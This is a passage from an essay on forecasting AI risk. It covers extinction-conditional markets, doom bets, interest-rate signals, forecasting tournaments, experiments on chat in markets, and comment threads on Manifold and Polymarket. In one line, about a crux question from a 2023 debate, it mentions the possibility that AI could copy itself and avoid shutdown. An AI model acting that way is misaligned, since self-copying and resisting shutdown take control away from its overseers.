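Multiplying the chain's forecasts gives 3.6%. The commenter thought the true figure was much higher, because fast progress at one step makes fast progress at the next more likely. The chain also has a gap, because a bad transition might not kill 10% of humanity. At the time, Metaculus's direct forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1.4%, less than half of what the chain gives for this decade alone. Splitting a question into steps makes each forecast clearer, but small errors multiply, and the events in the last steps may still leave nobody to score the forecasts.

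A conditional market cancels all bets unless some condition holds. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* is about AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. Its probabilities ranged from 4% to 66%, depending on which warning signs appear first. The 66% was for a world that has had an AI catastrophe and responded inadequately. With enough traders, such prices could show which warnings people consider important, but this market had only two traders. The condition also doesn't help YES holders collect their winnings, except any who are among the survivors.

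A market avoids the payout problem if it pays out only when humanity survives. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* is void if humanity is extinct, so the winners would be alive to collect. But its prices can show only which reason is likely if humanity survives, not how likely survival is.

This limit applies to any set of markets that pay out on the same date and only to survivors. Their relative prices depend on what happens if humanity survives. The chance of survival can affect only how much people will give up today for money on that date.

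### Paying the pessimist first

A private bet can make use of this by paying the pessimist in advance. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date.

If neither man cared about waiting, the bet would favour Yudkowsky whenever the chance of extinction was above 50%, because he receives $100 for certain and pays $200 only if humanity survives. Waiting lowers that figure. Suppose someone who was sure of surviving would want i more, in real terms, for each year she had to wait for her money. If she receives $1 now and repays $m after T years, she gains when the probability of extinction is above

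1 − (1 + i)^T / m

At 2% a year over thirteen years, a dollar today is worth $1.29 in 2030, and the threshold is 1 − 1.29/2, or 35%.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet, in which Greg Colbourn took $250 from Caplan and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. Caplan would double his money in less than four years, so Colbourn needs a higher probability of extinction to come out ahead. The table treats the period as four years.

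| Real yearly return wanted for waiting | Threshold for the 2017 bet | Threshold for the 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Any probability | 27% |

These thresholds apply to people who would otherwise spend the money. Caplan could have invested his $100 instead, and extinction would have wiped out the investment too. For someone who would otherwise invest the money, the bet beats investing if real returns are below 5.5% a year, whatever the chance of extinction. Caplan describes the bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level.

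A reader, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how such a bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do so. If the world survives, the 2026 bet costs Colbourn at least 19% a year above inflation. That is an expensive loan unless he has few other ways to borrow or wants the publicity.

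Credit risk makes the terms even harder to interpret. If Caplan thought there was a 90% chance that Yudkowsky would repay him if the world survives, his expected return would fall from 5.5% to 4.6% a year. Someone who expects the world to end may also save less and be less able to repay. The optimist could ask for collateral, but a pessimist who locks up $20,000 to receive $10,000 has less to spend in the time she thinks is left.

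The 2017 bet between Yudkowsky and Caplan did not necessarily reveal either man's odds. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets, and that the wager did not necessarily reflect a strong view. Other readers noted that the sums were too small to show much. Caplan remarks that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it sounds, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the debt.

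A bet can also be about the danger from AI without setting a date. One of Caplan's readers said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI with its own goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest and the risk of default, the reader gains on average if the chance of both happening is above 1%.

### Reading extinction risk from interest rates

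Millions of people trade money today for money later by buying bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that bond prices should therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save, and people who expect to be far richer have less reason to, because money will matter less to them later. In both cases fewer people lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

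The standard formula is the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they will die, g is the growth rate of the economy, and σ is how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, their benchmark for AI that serves human interests, gives 31%. An extinction risk of 2% a year, which adds up to 45% over thirty years, would raise the rate from 3% to about 5%.

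At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on thirty-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were either decisively rejecting the prospect of transformative AI within ten years or badly wrong. If they were wrong, the mispricing in US government bonds alone was worth about $1 trillion.

The evidence that growth affects interest rates is fairly good. In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. Their evidence on extinction is only indirect. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people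 invest less when they expect to die young, but they don't show what happens to interest rates when everyone faces the same risk.

The formula is also imprecise. With ordinary growth and no extinction risk, it predicts a rate of 3%, which is 1.4 points above the actual rate in 2022. That error is as large as the effect of a 1.4% annual risk of extinction, or about a one-in-three chance over thirty years. The method could detect a widespread belief that humanity had an even chance of dying within ten years, which would add nearly seven points to the rate, but it could easily miss a belief that the chance was 10% by 2050.

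A more basic objection is that bond traders face the same payout problem as YES holders. Suppose a trader knows that everyone will die in 2030. If she bets that interest rates will rise, she profits only if other investors become convinced in time for her to collect and spend the money, and they may remain unconvinced until the end. She could borrow and spend instead, but banks seldom make large, long-term loans without collateral, and her borrowing alone would not move the market. Pension fund managers who shared her belief could not realistically stop saving for their members' retirement.

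If AI caused rapid growth or visible damage years before any extinction, interest rates might rise early enough for someone who had bet on higher rates to profit. Low rates are therefore better evidence against a slow and obvious transformation than against a sudden catastrophe.

If interest rates did rise, it would be hard to tell why, because expecting either good or bad outcomes from AI would raise them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds another possible cause. In its model, the share of AI labour that each household controls depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete for wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially.

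Disasters with survivors may have the opposite effect, because people save more when they fear they will need the money. If investors expected a takeover to leave them alive but poor, real rates could fall. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that even economic growth "is not really one thing". If people expect growth to bring products not yet available, such as a treatment for ageing, they might save for them and hold rates down.

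### Paying forecasters for agreement

Another approach is to pay forecasters according to what other people think, which somebody can check before any catastrophe. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is about whether the median answer in the next survey of AI experts will exceed 5%. The survey settles the question, so whichever side wins can collect. In May 2026 the price was 69%, with 49 traders. The price depends on how experts answer surveys as well as on the danger.

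In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters into groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, used this method. If a forecaster expects the other group to have the same evidence and to reason as well as she does, her best guess at its median is her own honest estimate.

Rewarding a forecaster for predicting another group's median doesn't encourage her to report her own estimate when she thinks she knows better than the group. If she puts the chance of extinction at 30% and expects the group's median to be 3%, she earns the most by entering 3%. Choosing well-informed forecasters for the other group helps only if people agree on who is well informed, and they don't agree on that for AI risk.

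Self-resolving markets apply the same idea to trading. They can use Hanson's scoring rule but replace the real outcome with a later trader's forecast, f. Someone who moves the price from p to r receives

b × (f × ln(r/p) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)))

where b again sets the size of the payments. With b at 100 mana, a trader who moves the price from 10% to 20% gains 4.4 mana if the later forecast is 20% and loses 3.7 if it is 10%. She expects to earn most by setting the price to whatever she thinks the later forecast will be. If the later trader will see her forecast, learn from it and have further evidence of his own, that should be her honest estimate. The market can stop at random after any trade, so that nobody knows in advance whose forecast will count.

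But the calculation uses no facts about the world. If all the traders expect the final forecast to be 5% because earlier forecasts were, each does best to say 5%. An ordinary market can get stuck in the same way, but the real outcome eventually determines its payouts, so traders can lose by following the crowd.

A few Manifold questions are meant to be settled by better-informed judges in the future. One, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct*, is about the probability that people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe. In 2100, a poll of philosophers, forecasters, AI professionals and perhaps superintelligences will settle it. The price was 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. The experts will know that humanity survived, which may lead them to judge that the risk was low.

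Another pair of questions is meant to remove that bias. In 2100, a panel of experts will describe humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 to 2100 with a beta distribution. This curve has two parameters, alpha and beta, and its average is alpha / (alpha + beta). Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, one observed survival adds 1 to alpha, so Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign* appears to subtract that 1. If the panel chose an alpha of 2 and a beta of 1 after seeing humanity survive, the average would be 67%, and subtracting 1 from alpha would return it to 50%.

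This removes the effect of survival itself, but not the effect of whatever else the experts have learned. If humanity survived because AI turned out to be easy to control, they will have good reasons to call the risk low, and fewer panels will exist in futures where AI was hard to control. Traders would also have to wait until 2100 for their mana. Manifold's companion question, *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, had attracted three traders.

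## What discussion does to forecasts in experiments

A trader can infer from the price roughly what other people believe, but not why. If traders talk, they can also learn one another's reasons. Suppose one trader on an AGI question knows when a laboratory plans to release its next model, and another knows that an early version did badly in tests. If each told the other in a sentence, both could use both facts.

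Talk can also do harm. If many traders hear the same mistaken argument, their errors no longer cancel out. When n traders make errors of similar size, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, their average estimate is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Without any correlation, 305 traders count as 305. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about ten. Traders who expect to hear what others have found may also stop doing research of their own, and someone who already holds YES shares can post a misleading argument for nothing. In a laboratory, researchers control who knows what and who can talk, so they can study these effects separately.

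### Passing on private information

Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2020), in *Let's chat... When communication promotes efficiency in experimental asset markets*, had groups of 12 people trade a share worth 50, 240 or 490 francs, an experimental currency, with probabilities of 35%, 45% and 20%. Before each of 17 rounds, the researchers told every trader one value that the share did not have. If it was worth 240, six traders learned that it wasn't worth 50 and six that it wasn't worth 490. The two clues together identified the value, but with only their own clue, the first six would expect the share to be worth 317 francs on average and the others 157.

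In some sessions, traders could chat for a minute before each round by sending the messages "Not 50", "Not 240" and "Not 490" as often as they liked. The screen also showed each trader's reputation score, which was the percentage of other traders who were not blocking their messages. Prices in these sessions missed the true value by 19% on average, compared with 57% in sessions without chat.

Honesty cost traders money, because one trader's gain was another's loss. Even so, about 88% of the average trader's messages were consistent with the true value. Corgnet and colleagues think people dislike both lying and being seen to lie. To separate the two motives, they ran sessions without the scores or the option to block anyone. The proportion of misleading messages rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, and traders who misled others more now earned more. Chat still reduced the average pricing error, but by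 38 francs, compared with 77 when traders could see the scores. Because the researchers removed the scores and blocking together, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

Lies were unusually easy to spot in this game because six people held each clue. Anyone who falsely claimed that the share was not worth 240 would contradict everyone else's honest messages. Manifold users keep their names for years, which should make them care more about their reputations than players who got a new identifying letter every round. But a false claim about AGI in 2040 could also go unexposed for years.

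Chat also improved prices when traders could write freely, when they could talk during trading, and when a fifth of the clues were false. When two of the 12 traders knew the exact value and the rest knew nothing, these insiders revealed useful information in about 76% of cases, but the improvement in prices was not statistically significant. With only five sessions of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The published version, *Let's Chat… When Communication Promotes Efficiency in Experimental Asset Markets* (2023), also concludes that insiders limit the benefit of chat. A market where a few employees of AI laboratories trade with the public would resemble this case, since most traders would have no clues of their own with which to check the insiders' claims.

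### Relying on other people's research

Corgnet and colleagues gave their traders the clues, whereas forecasting AI takes work, such as reading technical papers or testing models. A trader may skip that work if she expects someone else to post the results.

In *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks and Asset Prices* (Halim, Riyanto and Roy, 2017), 192 students in groups of eight traded a share whose value depended on which of two urns a computer had picked. One urn held six black balls and four white, and the other held four black and six white. The share paid 10 units if the computer had picked the mostly black urn and nothing otherwise. Everyone saw two free draws from the chosen urn, and each trader could buy up to five more at 3 units each. In three of the four versions, the computer showed the draws each trader bought to some or all of the others, so nobody could lie about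 them or keep them secret.

The table shows how traders responded. The third column shows how far prices lagged behind the evidence, on a scale of 0 to 10. A positive number means the price stayed too close to 5, the value of a share when both urns are equally likely.

| Who saw a trader's purchases | Draws bought per trader | Lag of the price behind all the draws | Rounds in which the draws pointed to the wrong urn |
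|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 1.62 | 1.69 | 24% |
| One other trader, or four for the two traders at the centre | 1.40 | 0.81 | 31% |
| Two others | 0.91 | 0.35 | 31% |
| Everybody | 0.52 | −0.14 | 40% |

When every trader saw all the evidence, prices reflected it almost fully, but traders bought only a third as much of it. These two effects cancelled out, so the average gap between the price and the share's final value was practically the same as when traders kept their evidence to themselves.

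Buying fewer draws made sense for the traders. Each extra draw lowered a trader's profit by about as much as it cost, so those who relied on others kept more of their money. The sharing did not help people who only wanted to use the price as a forecast.

Full sharing may have had a small benefit that bad luck obscured. The evidence pointed to the wrong urn in 40% of the rounds with full sharing, although with about six draws in total this should happen only about a quarter of the time. When Halim and colleagues allowed for misleading evidence, prices were about half a point more accurate with full sharing than with none, but the difference was only borderline significant.

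Real traders can keep a discovery to themselves until they have bought their shares, which preserves some of the reward for research. On small Manifold questions that reward is slight, because correcting a five-point error may earn five cents.

### When everyone has the same information

Much of the evidence that people discuss on an AGI question is public, such as test scores, spending and release dates. Discussing it can clear up confusion about what it means, even though everyone already has the facts.

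Luengo, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Communication in Asset Market Experiments*, tested the effect of discussion in 72 markets with eight traders each. Nobody had private information, and the instructions explained how each share earned its value. In half the markets, traders could chat freely throughout. The researchers used three kinds of share and expected chat to help most with the hardest to value, which paid dividends while traders' cash earned interest.

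For the two simpler shares, chat made no reliable difference to how far prices were from the true value. For the most complex share, prices were off by an average of 59% of the share's value with chat and 100% without it, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Trading rounds with chat also lasted three minutes instead of two, so even this improvement may have come partly from the extra time.

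Luengo and colleagues used a language model to sort the messages by subject. For the hardest share, 39% of messages were about strategy in the markets where prices were furthest from the true value, compared with 20% in the other markets. Some traders in the badly mispriced markets wrote things like "go go go" to keep a rise going, while those in the other markets discussed what a reasonable price would be and how to earn interest safely. Across all three kinds of share, 7% of messages in the badly mispriced markets claimed that the share was too cheap, compared with 3% in the others. Traders made this claim just as often in badly mispriced markets where the share was already too expensive. Their enthusiasm may have caused the rise in prices or resulted from it.

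Richer conversation doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment by Steiger and Pelster that Luengo and colleagues describe, traders who could talk face to face produced larger bubbles than those who could only send one another "likes".

People who trade on AI risk may also get their information from sources with opposite leanings. In *Information bias, communication networks, and financial markets*, Brandts, Bayona and Vives describe an experiment that comes closer to this situation. In Valencia in December 2024, they gave eight traders private information about the value of a share. In some markets, everyone had the same unbiased source, and in others, subgroups had different biased sources. The traders then talked all together, in two separate groups, or not at all.

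According to a preliminary analysis, discussion made traders' estimates more accurate, especially when the information was unbiased. It also made prices more informative, with a strong improvement when sources were biased. A plausible explanation is that traders with opposite biases corrected one another. But even when all eight could talk, their estimates and the prices were worse with biased sources than with unbiased ones.

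Chat helped most when each trader had different information, had got it for free and could check what others said. It did little in the markets of Luengo and colleagues, where traders had no private information to combine. An AGI question falls between these cases. Traders mostly see the same test results, but one of them may have a better argument about what the results imply and can share it. Others can check its logic immediately, but they may have to wait years to find out whether its conclusion was right.

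### Seeing other people's estimates

People can influence one another without exchanging arguments. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students were in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing.

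Seeing other people's estimates brought the students closer together but did not make the group's average significantly more accurate. An identity shows how this can happen:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose the right answer is 60 and three people guess 20, 40 and 90. Their average is 50, which has a squared error of 100. The individual squared errors average 967, and the variance of the guesses is 867. If all three then move four fifths of the way towards the average, they guess 44, 48 and 58. The individual squared errors now average 135 and the variance is 35, but the group's average is still 50, so its squared error is still 100. The right answer is now outside the range of the guesses, so anyone who took the closer agreement as a sign of accuracy would be misled.

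Students who had seen other estimates became more confident, although their group was no more accurate. The right answer also tended to end up closer to the edge of the group's range. An observer who started in the middle of a group's sorted estimates had to include about one more student on each side before the selected estimates spanned the right answer.

*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) replied to this study with an experiment in which people could exchange reasons as well as numbers. Students in groups of eight to ten answered 16 questions, saw one another's first estimates and discussed each question online for 90 seconds. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of the questions, while students who answered twice on their own did not improve on any.

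Gürçay and colleagues conclude that the benefit of sharing information outweighed the loss of independence. But the improvement on 12 questions was in individual estimates, which can improve while the group's average stays as wrong as before, as in the example with three people. The result is therefore compatible with that of Lorenz and colleagues. A market price resembles a weighted average of traders' beliefs, so discussion could make most traders better informed without improving the price.

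The reply also proposes a formula for how people revise their estimates. If someone in a group of n thinks she is more accurate than c of the others, her new estimate is

(c / n) × her first estimate + (1 − c / n) × the group's median

In a group of ten, someone who expects to be more accurate than four of the others moves their forecast 60% of the way to the median. Confident people move less and so keep more influence over the group's average. This improves the average if they know more, but Gürçay and colleagues cite earlier studies that found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy.

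Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that whether influence helps also depends on the combination of people's first estimates and how far a few people dominate the network. The Zurich experiment shows why first estimates matter. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average above the truth. Students who moved towards the average they saw therefore often moved in the right direction, which may explain why their groups improved slightly.

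Metaculus hides the community prediction for a time after a question opens, so the first forecasters have to make up their own minds. Later forecasters can see it, and even the first ones may be influenced by a price they have just seen on Manifold for a similar question. A market can't easily hide its price, because traders need it to decide whether to buy. Sealed orders can hide it, but in Mantovani and Filippin's experiment they kept prices closer to 50% than open trading did.

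### Long debates about AI risk

A minute or two of chat may be too short to change anyone's mind about AI. From June to October 2022, the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were experts in these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with very good records on short-term questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. One aim was to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

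*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the course of a forecasting tournament, with the largest disagreement about AI. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

Some participants blamed the quality of the discussion. One superforecaster wrote in a post called *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the discussion lasted nearly three months but produced little after the first couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread people's attention over too many questions. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, but he failed to get many superforecasters to look closely at recent progress in AI, which they suspected was another round of hype.

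Another participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, estimated that only a third of his group had joined the discussion. One member had said that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Someone else thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages. These few people each saw only part of the tournament, but their impressions suggest that its failure to produce agreement is weak evidence about what a good debate could achieve.

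The Forecasting Research Institute organised a more intensive debate in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

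| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds, which give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Not all of this was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

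Lack of effort or misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement here than in the tournament, because both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. They also agreed on more than the table suggests. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

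The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large animals on continents where humans arrived. In eight weeks of discussion, each group could explain its starting point to the other, but neither got much new evidence about which was better.

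The participants therefore looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring them closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

Its calculations show why even an informative question may leave most of the disagreement in place. Take someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result. If the result would lower her forecast to 6.2%, its absence must raise her forecast to 29.7%, because her current forecast has to equal the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

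0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

She would count such a question as highly informative, yet she expects that it will most likely leave her slightly more worried than before.

Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks people would mainly take such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something new, but they might also want to agree with their peers.

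Later events have not shown which side should have changed its forecasts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions resolved by mid-2025.

A market price would have hidden most of this disagreement. Suppose each side in the 2023 debate had half the money, all its members held its median belief, and the traders had log utility and could somehow collect their winnings. The price would then have fallen from 12.6% to 10.1% over the eight weeks, though nobody in the market would have believed either number. Someone who saw only the price might conclude that the debate had persuaded people to worry less, although part of the fall came from the reaction to GPT-4 and the sceptics had become slightly more worried.

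## Comment threads under live markets

Outside the laboratory, anyone can post under a market, including people who have money on the outcome.

Traders in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* bet on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in this contest for school pupils by the end of 2025. Commenters shared links to results from DeepMind and OpenAI. One cited Apple researchers who had concluded that language models can't reason mathematically, and another replied that the winning system would probably be more than a language model. Others talked about their trades. One announced a standing offer to buy 10,000 mana of YES at 70%. Another, who had just bought more NO, claimed to trade at random, "so people should be eager to compete to give me good prices".

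A comment can contain useful evidence even when the commenter draws the wrong number from it. Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI* is about the next survey at a major AI conference. A commenter reported that an informal poll of 58 people in an AI safety chat channel at one such conference had an average answer of 32%. The commenter warned that this was too high, because safety researchers worry more than others and about half the respondents had chosen the range from 0 to 20%, which counted as 10% in the average. If they all meant zero, the average would fall to about 27%. But the question is about the median, and if half the respondents chose the lowest range, the median was roughly 20% or lower.

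Another comment in that thread explains why so few people had bet. The answer would almost certainly lie between 5% and 35%, so even someone with a perfect forecast could win little compared with the mana they had to tie up.

### Arguments about the criteria

Manifold users can bet on questions they write, as *Crowds Believe in You* notes, and they usually decide how those questions resolve. Traders therefore press question writers to say what would count.

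The olympiad question came from a public disagreement in 2022 between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano gave AI at most an 8% chance of a gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. The question would resolve YES if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, with the price at about 82%, a trader called AdamK proposed testing OpenAI's new model o3-mini on the 2024 problems, which could have settled the question within a week. Eric Neyman, another trader, objected that the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on, so only the 2025 olympiad could count. AdamK thought it was enough that the model had never seen the problems. A 10,000-mana purchase of NO and a 5,000-mana purchase of YES were made during this exchange. Christiano then wrote that he would judge by the 2025 olympiad alone and expected Yudkowsky to agree.

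Nothing about AI had changed, but one route to YES had closed. Suppose a is the chance of YES under the strict reading of a question, b is the extra chance under a generous reading, and c is the chance that whoever decides will choose the generous reading. A YES share is then worth

a + b × c

and a ruling moves its value to either a or a + b. If a trader gave AI a 75% chance of a gold in 2025, thought that the 2024 problems added 10 points, and put the chance that they would count at 60%, a share was worth 81 cents to her before Christiano's reply and 75 cents after it. The ruling also moved the earliest possible payout from a few weeks away to July. The thread doesn't show how far the price actually moved in response.

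On some AI questions, the argument over criteria can matter more than the technology. *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* had about 1,800 traders and a price of 33% in January 2025. Its author defined a hint as an official action that OpenAI would normally take only if it had AGI, such as excluding a system from Microsoft's licence while the partnership continued. The author promised to judge this personally and not to trade, but later deleted their account, and OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement.

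One trader complained that people were now "betting on how some mod will interpret" what the author and the other traders had meant. After OpenAI announced a strong result for its model o3 on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, a commenter wrote that this might count as a hint, and purchases of 6,000 mana of YES appear beside the comment. Someone later called the announcement a borderline hint but added that they did not think o3 was AGI "by any means". A person with that view could sensibly buy YES, so the 33% was a poor guide to whether traders expected AGI, or even to whether they expected OpenAI to believe it had built it.

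A question's criteria can also change without its author doing anything. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* relies on the public leaderboard of a later version of the same test. In April 2026, the test's organisers started comparing AI systems with the median human player on each level instead of the second best, and let a level that a system played very well count for up to 115%. The question's author was annoyed because people had already traded on the old meaning, but accepted the new scores because nobody could look up what the old ones would have been. The organisers estimated that scores would rise by about half a point, so the change should hardly have affected the price. A larger change would have moved mana from people who had bet on a late date to those who had bet on an early one.

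Manifold has an AI tool that turns such comments into dated updates to the question's description, so that later traders don't have to search the thread. It is uncertain whether the tool will use a given comment, and one user posted a question for traders to bet on how often it would, *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*.

Even on Polymarket, where people trade with real money, clarifications made after trading has begun help determine when and how a market resolves, according to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026). *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found formal disputes in only 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. The rate was 0.15% where a sports official's result settled the market and 1.01% where the researchers could not identify a source for the result. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules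 was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, probably because people write longer rules when they expect trouble.

Traders can also agree about the criteria and all be wrong. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market about American action in Iran by the end of April. Traders pushed the price almost to zero because they agreed that an operation to rescue the crew of an F-15E fighter did not meet the criteria, but the people who had bought NO then lost. The paper reports no known method for separating price moves based on forecasts of events from those based on forecasts of how somebody will read the rules.

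### Who comments and who trades

Comments come from a small and unusual group of users. *Electoral Predictions on Polymarket* (Dahlke, Mine and colleagues, 2026) covers 30.5 million trades and 384,586 comments on 959 election-related events between May 2023 and September 2025. Of the 778,634 accounts in the data, 94.4% traded but never commented or reacted to a comment. Only 30,477 accounts, or 3.9%, posted a comment, and about a third of those never traded on an election.

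The most active 1% of commenters wrote 36% of the comments, and the top 10% wrote 76%. Trading was even more concentrated, with 1% of traders responsible for 74% of the money, but the biggest traders were not necessarily the most active commenters. Among accounts that did both, those that traded more often also tended to comment more often, but the correlation was only 0.28 (on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect match).

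Dahlke and colleagues also found 31,349 cases in which an account both traded and commented on the same event, and in 90.2% of them the trade came first. The median gap between the first trade and the first comment was about 21 hours. Most people who do both therefore seem to comment on a position they already hold. They may be trying to persuade others to push the price their way, or they may just take more interest in a question once they have money in it.

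Given the order of events, people probably don't often talk themselves into their first trade by writing a comment. But the order can't show whether comments influence readers, because someone who reads an argument, buys shares and never posts would be counted among the 94.4% of accounts that only trade.

### What comments predict

If comments influence readers, the thread should help predict what happens in the market next. Sultan and Morstatter (2026), in *The Conversation Turns First*, tested this on 79 non-political Polymarket markets with 63,720 comments. Each market had more than 100 comments and was the only one in its event, so each thread belonged to one price. They divided each market's life into six-hour blocks and stopped once the winning share had closed a day at 99 cents or more, because almost nothing was left to predict.

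Sultan and Morstatter trained their statistical models on some markets and tested them on others. In the main test of trading activity, a model predicted whether any of the next three blocks would be among the busiest fifth in that market's life. They ran this test on blocks that contained at least one comment and followed a week in which the price had crossed 50 cents or moved by at least 10 cents. Heavy trading followed 60.6% of these blocks on average, because the markets were already active and a busy block could come at any point in the next three.

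They scored the models by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Each model ranks all the blocks by predicted likelihood of heavy trading. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of blocks so far that were followed by heavy trading, and recall is the share of all such blocks found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over every level of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.606.

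A model given only measures of comment volume, such as the number of comments and commenters, scored 0.786. One given only past trading data scored 0.790, and one given both scored 0.793.

The table compares this result with the study's other main tests. Scores for the direction of buying are ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The other rows use PR-AUC.

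| What the models predicted | Guessing | Comments only | Trading and price history only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trading within 18 hours | 0.606 | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.793 |
| More trading over the next 18 hours than now | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| Which outcome attracts more buying over the next 18 hours | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.780 | 0.788 |
| A change of leading outcome within 24 hours | 0.120 | 0.158 | 0.515 | 0.517 |

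Comments predict trading less well than the near-tie in the first row suggests. The model using comments ranked the blocks well, but its yes-or-no predictions were right 61.2% of the time, hardly better than the 60.6% from always predicting heavy trading. The model with past trading was right 68.5% of the time. When Sultan and Morstatter included blocks without comments, which were about 70% of the total, past trading scored 0.745 and comments 0.685. Comments also did little to predict whether trading would increase. A busy thread seems to be mainly a sign that a market is in a period of heavy trading.

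Comments were more useful than past trading in markets that lasted three weeks or less (0.766 to 0.718), but less useful in longer markets (0.798 to 0.833). Most questions about AGI stay open for years, so they belong with the longer markets, though Sultan and Morstatter did not report results for AI questions separately.

To study the direction of buying, they compared the dollars spent on the two outcomes, A and B:

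(A − B) / (A + B)

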